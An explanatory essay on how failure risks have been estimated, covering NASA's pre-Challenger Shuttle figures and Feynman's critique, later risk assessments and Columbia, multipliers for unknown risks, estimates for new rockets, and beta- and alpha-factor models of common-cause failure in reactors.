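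NASA gave two reasons for preferring judgement to data. Verifying a very small probability would take too many tests to be practical, and standard failure rates were, in its experience, too pessimistic for spacecraft built to carry people. The first reason is correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a failure. But that also means NASA had no evidence for its figure. The second reason justifies some reduction, and Feynman allowed for one when he lowered the rate from 1 in 25 to below 1 in 100. But going from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000 requires a 2,000-fold reduction.

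The document also argued that because the Shuttle carries people, its probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability is close to 1 or that it ought to be. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, partly answered this question at the March hearing, five weeks after the accident. He called 1 in 1,000 "probably a little pessimistic" and put the real risk at 1 in 100,000, which he described as NASA's "design objective", so NASA was using its target as its estimate. Asked where the number came from, he said that NASA had relied on engineering judgement in reviewing the design because it did not feel it had a statistical database.

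The way officials used the number also suggests that nobody calculated it. They gave 1 in 100,000 as the probability of a booster fracture, of a main engine failure and of the loss of the whole Shuttle. These figures cannot all be right, because either a booster fracture or an engine failure could destroy the Shuttle. A fault tree would therefore combine the two under an OR gate, and two independent causes at 1 in 100,000 each give a total of about 2 in 100,000.

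The NASA figures did end up in a tree, as inputs. Ernest Johnson (1985), in *Light-Weight Radioisotope Heater Unit Safety Analysis Report*, assessed the risk from 101 small plutonium heaters that Galileo also carried. He took his launch accident probabilities from the NASA document, including 4 in 10 million for a malfunction of the left booster in the first two seconds, which would have produced the most violent explosion. He then followed each accident through to a possible release of plutonium. For one type of explosion during the first two minutes, the calculation was

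0.0000095 × 0.0042 ≈ 0.00000004, or 4 in 100 million

The first number is NASA's probability of the explosion, and the second is the chance that the explosion would release plutonium from the heaters. If the true chance of the explosion was 1,000 times higher than NASA's figure, the result was 1,000 times too low, however carefully the engineers had tested the heaters.

After the accident, NASA revised the same document, adding fault trees for each phase of the mission. GE Astro Space's *Final Safety Analysis Report for the Galileo Mission* (1988) gives the new probability of a booster failure during ascent as 3.8 in 1,000. About two-thirds of that is from loss of thrust, which the 1985 rating for fractures did not cover. The remaining 1.3 in 1,000 or so is still about 130 times the 1985 rating.

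### The O-rings

Feynman accepted that flight experience cannot measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because at that rate the record would show only perfect flights. But if the true rate is much higher, flights will also show faults and near failures. Shuttle flights had shown both, and reactor analysts call such events precursors.

The most important precursors were in the booster joints, each sealed by two rubber O-rings about a quarter of an inch (6 mm) thick and 37 feet (11 m) around. Pressure inside the rocket made its wall bow outwards, which opened the joint slightly and lifted the rings off their seats. Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, had expected the pressure to squeeze the rings tight, but its engineers discovered the opening before the Shuttle first flew. On several flights, hot gas eroded the rings or blew past them.

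On an earlier flight, 51-C, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one radius. Officials reviewing Challenger's flight before launch concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman objected to this use of "safety factor". An engineer who designs a bridge to hold three times the expected load is allowing for extra loads and flaws in the material. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for cracks. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so the erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint. They could not say what would stop the next flight from causing three times as much damage.

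NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data. It assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, and some data points lay at twice or half the fitted value. Because of this scatter alone, actual erosion could be twice the prediction, which would cut a margin of three to 1.5. That remaining margin also had to cover errors in the formula's other constants and in the strength of the gas jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty around the joint. Gas had also blown past rings that had not eroded through, a kind of failure the model left out.

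The launch was also unusually cold, at 29°F (−2°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. At a public hearing, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp, put it in ice water and showed that it did not spring back. Both the 1 in 100 and the 1 in 100,000 are averages over all flights. The risk that morning was probably well above the average because no earlier flight had launched in such cold.

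### Standards that loosened

Reviewers accepted the O-ring damage because the Shuttle had flown with it before. Feynman compared this to playing Russian roulette and taking the first empty chamber as proof that it is safe to pull the trigger again. Each successful flight led reviewers to accept more damage, so the estimated risk fell when it should have risen.

He looked at the main engines to find out whether the problem went beyond the boosters, and found a similar history in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. NASA's original rule, like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two test engines had each run twice as long without failing. The FAA counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in blades that had run for the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and responded by setting the limit at 1,375 seconds.

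Officials answered the objection that the factor of two had gone by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Half of that is 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 looked cautious. But two other turbines with at least as much running time had 17 cracked blades between them. The last inspection before the one at 1,375 seconds had been at 1,100, so the cracks could have started at any time in between, and later tests found some at 1,150. Officials finally stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections between flights to catch them, since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and no blade had broken off. He complained that NASA did not know this well enough to rely on it.

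The flight software group avoided the relaxing of standards seen elsewhere at NASA by judging safety on test results alone. A separate group tested every change as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. Only about six had been found.

### Estimates for the main engines

The estimates for the main engines varied as widely as those for the whole vehicle. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought they would cause a mission to fail 1 or 2 times in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center, which was responsible for the engines, said 1 in 300. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA management said 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to NASA management than to Marshall's engineers, so the split was not simply between engineers and managers.

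Feynman later described a meeting at Marshall where he asked three engineers and a manager to write down their estimates. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200, slightly worse than the figure in his appendix. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When pressed, he said the engines were 100% reliable, then added "minus epsilon". Feynman asked what epsilon was, and he said 1 in 100,000.

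The engines, unlike the Shuttle as a whole, had a substantial operating record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. Feynman took the drop as a sign that many of the fixes had worked, and guessed that at least one new problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies at least one failure in 500 engine-missions. The Shuttle has three engines, but some failures would be contained and it could abort with two engines, so he concluded that the chance of the engines ruining a mission was no lower than 1 in 500. Known but unsolved problems would add to this. With no credit for fixes, the three failures in the last 125,000 seconds give a chance of 1 in 83 per engine per mission.

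Management's figure is hard to reconcile with any reading of this record. Three engines running for 500 seconds each make 1,500 engine-seconds per mission, so one failure in 100,000 missions is one in 150 million engine-seconds, or 600 times the engines' total running time. Even if only 1 in 100 serious engine failures would have ruined a mission, and only the last three are counted, the chance per mission is still about 1 in 2,800, 36 times management's figure.

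### One loss in 25 flights

If each flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − p)^25. The table applies this formula to the pre-accident estimates. The two booster rows double the rate for a single rocket.

| Estimate | What it covers | Per flight | Chance of at least one in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | Whole Shuttle | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
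| Wiggins, lower case | Whole Shuttle, launch only | 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Wiggins, higher case | Whole Shuttle, launch only | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Marshall engineers | Main engines only | 1 in 300 | 8% |
| Working engineers | Whole Shuttle | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Teledyne | Boosters only | 1 in 50 | 40% |
| Record of mature solid-fuel rockets | Boosters only | 1 in 25 | 64% |

A record of 24 successful flights followed by a loss is about 790 times as likely under the engineers' failure rate of 1 in 100 as under management's 1 in 100,000. Someone who thought management's figure was 99 times as likely to be right before the accident should have favored the engineers' figure by about 8 to 1 afterward. Both figures were in circulation before the accident, so nobody chose them to fit it.

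The accident gives only a rough estimate of the true loss rate, because one loss in 25 flights is consistent with anything from about 1 in 490 to 1 in 6 (a 90% interval). The engineers' figure, Teledyne's figure and the record of mature rockets all fall within that interval, so the accident can't show which is closest to the true rate. Both Wiggins cases fall outside it.

### Overconfidence and fault trees

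Feynman suggested that NASA may have used management's figure to assure the government of its success and keep its funding, or that the managers may have sincerely believed it, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. He later favored a mixture of the two, in which NASA exaggerated to win over Congress and NASA's leaders then preferred not to hear about difficulties, though he said that many people had told him this was wrong. The history in IEEE Spectrum gives some support to the first explanation. In 1969 a NASA planning group wanted the Shuttle to be as safe as a commercial jet, and in the early 1970s the program's survival depended on convincing a skeptical White House and Congress that the Shuttle would be reliable. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, said that some people there "began to confuse desire with reality".

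Either way, the 1 in 100,000 figure is good evidence that NASA was overconfident but weak evidence about fault trees, because NASA used it in place of a calculation. The estimates that held up best came from people who counted past failures, which doesn't require a fault tree.

A fault tree might not have given the right answer either. Each joint had two O-rings, and an analyst could easily have put them under an AND gate as independent backups. If each ring had a 1 in 300 chance of failing, the calculated failure probability for the joint would have been 1 in 90,000, close to management's figure. But the rings were not independent, because the same movement of the joint lifted both and the same cold stiffened both.

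We can learn more about formal assessments from the Wiggins study than from the 1985 rating. The contractor collected the relevant failure data and carried out a quantitative assessment, but the committee paying for the work replaced the most important input with a lower one. Anyone who saw only the final estimate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would have thought it was the result of the analysis.

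## How well did the Shuttle's later risk assessments do?

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident asked for an outside audit of how NASA judged risk. A National Research Council committee carried it out and published *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* in 1988. NASA had meanwhile reviewed its failure analyses, and its list of critical parts had grown from 2,369 to 4,686, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon. NASA policy required a waiver to fly each of these parts, so each needed a written argument for keeping it. The committee thought these arguments served to justify the existing design and saw little effort to change the design to prevent the failures.

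A list of nearly 5,000 critical parts doesn't show which to fix first. A part that would destroy the Shuttle if it failed but hardly ever fails can matter less than several redundant parts that often fail together. The Council recommended that NASA apply probabilistic risk assessment to the Shuttle as early as possible, expand its failure databases and build up a staff of statisticians, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), a review by Congress's auditors of what NASA had done since.

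NASA began with two trial studies in the late 1980s, one on the auxiliary power units and one on the system that pressurizes the main propellant tanks. Both found that a few parts accounted for most of the risk, and they identified important failure scenarios that the earlier reviews had missed. Parts that NASA ranked below its top level of criticality contributed as much as 30% of the risk. The study of the power units also found that redundancy adds some risk, because each extra unit is another possible source of hydrazine leaks, and hydrazine can burn or explode.

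By 1996 NASA still relied mainly on its engineers' judgement. It had paid Science Applications, the firm involved in the reactor precursor study, for the first risk assessment of a complete Shuttle mission, finished in April 1995. GAO found that only one NASA employee had managed to run the model on a NASA computer, using outdated software. A senior official told managers to feel free to use it as a "limited tool in the risk management tool box". NASA argued that the Shuttle had far less data than reactor analysts, who can draw failure rates from hundreds of plants. Sparse data is a reason to expect wide uncertainty, but a weak reason to avoid a method meant for systems with few accidents.

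In July 1996 NASA's administrator asked the agency's own experts to build a model of the Shuttle's risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe its early state, drawing on a review by an expert panel on which Paté-Cornell had served. Two NASA centers modeled different parts of the Shuttle under different ground rules. The software treated accident sequences as independent even when they had events in common, and the models assumed that astronauts made almost no mistakes. Some simplifications instead raised the estimated risk, such as the assumption that the failure of a top-ranked part always destroys the vehicle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon could not tell whether the total was too high or too low.

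### The estimates and the two losses

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and was lost twice, with Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. The table compares this record with the main estimates. The 2006 and 2009 figures come from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues. The 1998 figure comes from a chart in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by two consultants and a NASA safety official (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The last figure comes from a newspaper story about an internal NASA study, reproduced in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011).

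| Year | Estimate by | Loss per flight | Range | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | – | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Before 1986 | Working engineers | 1 in 100 | – | 39% |
| 1989 | Independent study for the Galileo launch, ascent only | 1 in 78 (median) | – | 52% |
| 1995 | Science Applications, whole mission | 1 in 145 (median) | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | 24% |
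| 1998 | Limited-scope assessment, probably NASA's own | 1 in 234 | – | 11% |
| 2006 | NASA, full-scope model | 1 in 67 (mean) | 1 in 45 to 1 in 100 | 60% |
| 2009 | NASA, same model revised | 1 in 85 (mean) | 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 | 47% |
| 2011 | NASA, for the last flights | 1 in 90 | – | 44% |

The last column gives the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^135 − 135p(1 − p)^134, where p is the chance of loss per flight. The Shuttle's actual record of two losses rules out management's figure but does little to separate the six later estimates, which all lie within the 90% interval for the loss rate, about 1 in 380 to 1 in 22.

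Testing each early estimate only on the flights that came after it is fairer, and the results refute none of the estimates. The Shuttle flew 67 times after April 1995 and was lost once. At a risk of 1 in 145 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in those flights was 37%. At 1 in 234, the chance of at least one loss in the 42 flights after 1998 was 16%. The Galileo study covered only the ascent. After the study, the Shuttle flew 107 times without another loss during ascent, which had a 25% chance of happening at 1 in 78.

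The estimates fell by a factor of three between 1989 and 1998, while the Shuttle was flying without a loss, though the scope of the studies also changed. After Columbia, the estimate rose to 1 in 67. Hamlin and colleagues wrote in 2009 that their result of 1 in 85 "highly agrees with flight history", which then stood at two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model, so the agreement is a consistency check, not a successful prediction. The comparison also sets an estimate for the improved Shuttle of 2009 against an average over every version that had flown.

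Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, analysts and managers contributed to the 2009 assessment's model, and outside experts reviewed it. Ten scenarios made up 74% of the estimated risk. The largest was a strike by a micrometeoroid or a piece of orbital debris, at 1 in 277. The model left out spacewalks, hazards from particular payloads and work on the ground before launch.

### The tile study and Columbia

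In the early 1990s, after several missions returned with damaged heat-shield tiles, NASA commissioned Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck to estimate how much of the Shuttle's risk came from the tiles. They attributed about 10% of the total to the black tiles on the underside, which protected the aluminum skin during re-entry. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk, so inspectors could concentrate on those before each flight.

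Only two tiles had come off in flight by then, and neither loss damaged the skin beneath. One tile had a weak bond, and the other had been hit by debris, probably insulation from the external fuel tank. NASA's Marshall center managed the tank and its Kennedy center managed the tiles, so it took a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile to establish the link between the two. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) cited this as a dependency that a model assembled part by part could miss.

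On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. According to the accident board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, a piece of foam insulation came off the tank during launch and struck the left wing at about 775 feet per second (236 m/s). The foam punctured a reinforced carbon panel on the wing's leading edge, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry.

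The tile study therefore identified the source of debris, kind of damage and phase of flight involved in the loss about ten years ahead, although it studied tiles and the hole was in a carbon panel. Its estimate also looks low. If the whole Shuttle's risk was 1 in 145, a tenth of that is 1 in 1,450 per flight. The 2006 assessment put the risk from launch debris hitting the heat shield at 1 in 250, almost six times as high. The figures differ partly because they cover different things and partly because a change to the foam in the late 1990s made debris strikes more common.

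NASA redesigned the tank before the next flight, in 2005, but that flight shed another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. SpaceNews (2005) reported that foam loss from that spot had not been among the top risks expected for the mission. Wayne Hale, a senior Shuttle manager, said that NASA had wrongly thought it "understood the mechanism for foam loss". NASA had focused mainly on foam loss for two years, so the episode illustrates how hard it is to estimate the probability of a failure whose mechanism engineers only partly understand.

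### The risk in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest risk model to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. For each of several key flights, the analysis changed the model to match the Shuttle's design at the time, but kept what NASA had learned from 30 years of flying about foam, O-rings and other hazards.

The hindsight estimate for the first flight was a 1 in 12 chance of loss. The newspaper story gave somewhat worse odds, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. With the newspaper's figures, the expected number of losses in those 25 flights is 2.6, and the chance of one or none is about 25%. So either the crews were moderately lucky or the hindsight figures are somewhat too high.

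The figures even include a risk from the flight software, whose testing Feynman had admired. Orr (2015), which analyzes dangerous errors in that software, cites a NASA estimate that the first flight had a 1 in 600 chance of a software error destroying the Shuttle during ascent and the ejection seats failing to save the crew.

Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps and not in the smooth curve that engineers usually expect as a system matures. It barely improved over the first 25 flights. Benjamin and colleagues give the sizes of the main steps:

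- The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%.
- Around the 93rd flight, in 1998, NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the foam, and the extra debris raised the risk by about 80%.
- The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

The risk fell in steps because the total is the sum of the risks from each hazard. If an unrecognized hazard makes up four-fifths of the total, halving every recognized risk lowers the total by only 10%. The total cannot fall much until the large hazard is found, and for the Shuttle that took an accident both times.

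We can also estimate a rough minimum for the risk of Columbia's last flight. If the changes after the accident cut the risk by 35%, and it did not rise again before the final Shuttle flights, when it was 1 in 90, then the risk before the changes was at least 1 in 58. That is four times the 1998 estimate and two and a half times the 1995 median.

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle program in 2011, was only partly right when he said that in the early years "there was no way to know" the real risk. The worst early estimate was 10,000 times too low, and the evidence against it was available at the time. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a 1990 paper by Stanley Kaplan, who showed that a statistical analysis of the near misses before Challenger could have pointed to a much higher risk. But the working engineers, who had no stake in a low number, estimated 1 in 100, which was also well below the hindsight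 figure of 1 in 10.

### An allowance for unknown risks

Benjamin and colleagues estimated how far off a good risk assessment would have been if NASA had done one early on. In the hindsight model, they set the risks from launch debris and solid rocket motor failure to their present-day values, as though neither accident had happened. This gave them an estimate of the known risk. Before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times the known risk, and before the 87th flight it was about three times.

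If the risk was 1 in 10, as estimated in hindsight, a detailed assessment in January 1986 would have put it at about 1 in 50. That would have been five times too low, but 2,000 times higher than the figure NASA's managers were using.

The factor of five may be too small, because the calculation removes only two hazards and others were also added to the model late. After Columbia, NASA re-examined how much damage the carbon panels could take. Hamlin and colleagues say that this alone would have roughly doubled the estimated risk from orbital debris if NASA had not also introduced inspection and repair in orbit. An analyst in 1986 would not have had that result. The calculation is also biased in the other direction, because the two hazards that caused accidents are the ones whose probabilities look highest afterwards.

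From this and other records, Benjamin and colleagues derived a multiplier for new systems:

total risk = known risk × (1 + r)

Here r is the ratio of the unknown and underappreciated risk to the known risk. An underappreciated risk is one that engineers have identified but rated far too low, as NASA did with the O-rings. If an assessment gives 1 in 500 and r is 4, the total is 1 in 100. Their suggested values depend on how an organization builds and runs the system:

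| r | Conditions | Model case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent uses, and the failure rate has leveled off | Several rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Either moderate time pressure and cost on a par with safety, or new technology under pressure with safety first | Atlas |
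| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule on a par with safety | Space Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, technology far beyond experience | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz |

They use a ratio because the fix for one hazard often protects against others. After Columbia, NASA introduced a survey of the heat shield to find foam damage, but the survey could also find damage from orbital debris. When a fix protects against only one hazard, this reasoning fails and the unknown risk stays the same.

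Benjamin and colleagues support the values with evidence from outside spaceflight. Early failure rates of some hydro-mechanical equipment were up to 12 times the mature rates, and those of Army systems up to six times. They attribute a factor of two to better technology, which leaves factors of six and three. For reactors, they count three core melts in 15,000 reactor-years, four times the rate of 1 in 20,000 that WASH-1400 predicted. They attribute only Fukushima to a known risk, because WASH-1400 left out the control-room problems that made Three Mile Island so serious and Chernobyl began with operator errors outside the scope of the risk analyses of the day. The rate from known risks is then 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. This match rests on a single accident, and they concede that some people would also call Fukushima an underappreciated risk.

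The multiplier for nearly every category also rests on one rocket family. For Atlas, Delta and the Soviet rockets, Benjamin and colleagues had no early risk assessment to compare with the record, so they took the "known" risk from the curve of failures over time. The ratios for these rockets therefore measure how much they improved, which may differ from how wrong an assessment would have been. The Delta entry also does not match its data, because total and known risk were about equal at the start, which would make r close to 0.

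The result also depends on which row of the table the assessor chooses. NASA's managers in 1985 would probably not have agreed that schedule ranked equal with safety, and ranking safety first lowers r from 4 to 2. The multiplier assumes that the known risk comes from a competent assessment. Even with the Shuttle's own value of r, management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 rises only to 1 in 20,000.

### Estimates for new rockets

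The most direct check on an assessment of a new rocket is how often new rockets fail. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018), Robert Cross of NASA and William Vesely, a co-author of the agency's fault-tree handbook, examined the first two launches of each new or substantially modified American rocket since 1980. They left out developers with fewer than five previous successful launches. They found 15 failures in 151 launches, or 1 in 10, with a 90% range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. This is about what the hindsight study found for the early Shuttle, although that study's figure counts only the loss of the crew and vehicle, while Cross and Vesely count any failed mission.

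They say that risk assessments have historically given much lower figures for early flights because those assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after engineers have found and fixed its early design errors, faulty installation and lapses in quality control. They say the assessment for the Space Launch System, the rocket NASA built to send astronauts to the Moon, needs an addition for early failures.

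To estimate that addition, they worked out failure rates for each type of part on first and second flights. First-stage liquid engines, for example, failed twice in 203 uses, a rate of 0.00985 per use. The chance that a rocket with three of them loses at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00985)³, or 0.029. Adding solid motors, upper-stage engines, separation systems, steering and avionics gave a total failure probability of 0.134, or about 1 in 7, for a hypothetical rocket. If the rocket then flies without failure, the estimate drops to 1 in 14 after one flight, 1 in 41 after five and 1 in 75 after ten.

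A developer that reuses proven parts or tests thoroughly can claim some of this experience before the first flight. Cross and Vesely combine the two kinds of estimate with the formula

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

where p₀ is the figure from the risk assessment, pₑ is the early-flight figure, and f is the share of early-flight risk that remains. With f at 1 the rocket gets no credit for experience, and with f at 0 it counts as mature. For an upper-stage engine with a long record on other rockets, they set f at 0.12. In their example, credit of this kind for several parts lowered the first-flight estimate from 0.134 to 0.089, or about 1 in 11.

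The choice of f can matter more than anything in the fault trees. Suppose a risk assessment gives 1 in 200 for the rocket above. With f at 0.12, the combined figure is

0.88 × 0.005 + 0.12 × 0.134 ≈ 0.02, or about 1 in 49

so more than three-quarters of the answer comes from the record of other rockets, even after the developer has claimed most of the available credit. Cross and Vesely leave f to the judgement of whoever assesses the developer's testing and quality control, and they warn that new technology may fail in ways no earlier rocket has. For a crewed launch, the result is an upper estimate of the danger to the crew during ascent, because some failed missions end without harm to the vehicle and an escape system can save a crew when the rocket is lost. It does not cover the rest of the flight, including re-entry, when Columbia broke up.

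## Why do redundant parts fail together, and how much does that add?

Designers install backup parts in reactors and spacecraft, but a backup helps only if it survives whatever disabled the first part. In the accidents described so far, it often did not. One movement of Challenger's booster joint lifted both O-rings, and closed valves blocked the backup feedwater at Three Mile Island. The Browns Ferry fire of March 1975 disabled several different safety systems that the designers had meant to be independent.

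In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), the outside reviewers of WASH-1400, called the Browns Ferry fire the most serious accident at an American commercial light-water reactor up to then. Human error started the fire. Safety rules required the cables of redundant systems to run apart, so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both systems, but parts of the plant were built in violation of those rules.

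The reactor had eleven relief valves, which the crew needed to keep the pressure low enough for most of the available pumps to add water. Seven failed early in the fire. The other four worked for five and a half hours and then failed too, which began the period when only small pumps could feed the reactor.

### The last four valves

The WASH-1400 team's draft, published in August 1974, seven months before the fire, included no figure for large electrical fires. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the team added one to the final version, and it did not significantly change the results. The overall core melt estimate fell slightly, from 6 to 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, after the team corrected small errors elsewhere.

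The team estimated a 1 in 300 chance that the Browns Ferry fire would lead to a core melt. Part of its analysis concerned the last four valves, whose failure would have been more dangerous earlier, when the core was boiling off water faster. The team assumed that the valves failed at random, at a constant rate, and took the observed 5.5 hours as the average time to failure. The chance of failure within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/5.5), so the chance that the valves would have failed sooner than they did is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

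In this model, the chance of failing before the average failure time is always 63%, so the team would have got the same figure whether the valves lasted ten minutes or ten days on average.

Lewis and colleagues objected that the valves had not failed at random. All four ran on compressed air from the same tank, and the crew emptied it by using the valves repeatedly to hold the pressure down. By the team's reasoning, the reviewers wrote, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one. A fault tree could have included the tank running out of air as a single event beneath all four valves, like the loss of the electrical supply in the earlier pump example. The analysts would then have needed to know how much air the tank held and how often the crew would use the valves.

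The reviewers also declined to say whether 1 in 300 was roughly right, because they thought chance had played little part in what happened that day. In their view, an outcome is a near miss only if chance decided it. A meteorite that lands within a hundred yards of someone is a near miss, but cars that pass within five feet on a two-way street are not, because their drivers are steering them. This is a good objection to the formula for the valves, but a weaker one to giving the fire a probability at all. Someone assessing the next fire doesn't know how often the crew will need the valves, and can reasonably express that ignorance as a probability.

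### Failures without warning

If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, it happens once in a million occasions. After 10,000 occasions, the chance of having had the accident is only about 1%, but the operators will have seen about 300 single failures and three double ones. Lewis and colleagues saw this as an advantage of independent safeguards, because engineers can learn from the partial failures and fix the causes.

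A shared cause can make three redundant parts fail at once, with no single or double failure beforehand. A long record without double failures is therefore good evidence that independent failures are rare, but weaker evidence that shared causes are. Shared causes are also hard to measure, because each may have caused failures only once or never.

### The beta factor

The beta factor (β), the share of a part's failures that also disable its backups, is the usual way to put a number on shared causes. If each pump fails with probability p when the crew needs it, the pair can fail in two ways: a shared cause disables both pumps, with probability βp, or each pump fails for its own reasons, with probability (1 − β)p × (1 − β)p. Adding the two gives

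P(both fail) = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both parts fail is 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.00108. This is about 11 times the probability if the parts failed independently, which is p², or 0.0001. In the basic pump example, the accident frequency rises from 1 to about 11 in a million per year.

For larger groups the first term becomes (1 − β)p multiplied by itself once per pump, and the second term stays the same.

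| Identical pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |

If the pumps failed independently, each extra pump would make total failure 100 times rarer. With the beta factor, a second pump makes total failure about nine times rarer, a third reduces its probability by 7%, and a fourth by less than 0.1%. The probability cannot fall below βp however many pumps the plant has, so identical spares can reduce it by at most a factor of 1/β, here 10, compared with a single pump.

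Dividing the formula by p² gives the ratio of a pair's failure probability to the estimate that assumes independence. This ratio is (1 − β)² + β/p, so it grows as the parts become more reliable. With β at 0.1, it is about 2 for pumps that each fail 1 time in 10 and about 100 for pumps that each fail 1 time in 1,000. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three parts that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If only 1% of failures have a shared cause, all three parts fail together 10,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

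The formula also changes which improvements are worth making. If the pumps failed independently, halving each pump's failure probability would make the pair fail a quarter as often, but with β at 0.1 the pair fails about half as often. Halving β achieves nearly as much. Builders can lower β by buying pumps of different designs, putting them in separate rooms or having different crews maintain them.

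### When a shared cause spares some of the parts

The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every part in the group. This is always true of a pair but often false of a larger group, so the table above understates how much the third and fourth pumps help. Analysts have two main refinements. The Multiple Greek Letter model keeps β and adds factors for the chance that a failure which has spread to one other part also spreads to a third, a fourth and so on. The alpha-factor model sorts failure events by the number of parts that failed. For example, α₂ is the share of events in which exactly two parts failed. American reactor assessments mostly use one of these two models, according to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*.

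Reactor data support the refinement. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reproduces a tally of 321 shared-cause events at American reactors between 1995 and 2005. The shared cause fully disabled every part at the same time in 25 of the 80 events involving pairs of parts, 5 of the 99 involving groups of three or four, and 2 of the 142 involving groups of five or more.

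The table below applies the alpha factors from those years to pumps that each fail 1 time in 100.

| Identical pumps | Share of a pump's failures that disable the whole group | All fail | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% | 1 in 2,300 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1 in 5,600 | 180 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1 in 6,700 | 15,000 |

A third pump now makes total failure about two and a half times rarer, which may be worth paying for, but it would make total failure 100 times rarer if the pumps failed independently. A fourth pump reduces the probability of total failure by only about a sixth.

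### Estimating beta from operating records

American analysts take these shares from a database of shared-cause failures that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. To build it, analysts read the failure reports that plants file and judge, for each event, how badly each part had degraded, how close together in time the parts failed, and how confident they are that the cause was the same. An event in which one pump failed and a second was running poorly can therefore count as a fraction of a joint failure. Two analysts classify each event, a risk analyst checks the results, and outside experts review them. Ma and colleagues still describe the classification as subject to engineering judgement, because different analysts can read the same report differently.

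The values of α₂ for pairs are shares of events, and β is a share of one part's failures. A joint event contains two part failures and a single event only one, so the conversion is

β = 2α₂ / (1 + α₂)

| Failure data from | α₂ for a pair | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1995 | 4.7% | 9% |
| 1985–2003 | 3.1% | 6% |
| 1991–2005 | 4.1% | 8% |
| 1991–2007 | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1995–2005 | 1.7% | 3% |

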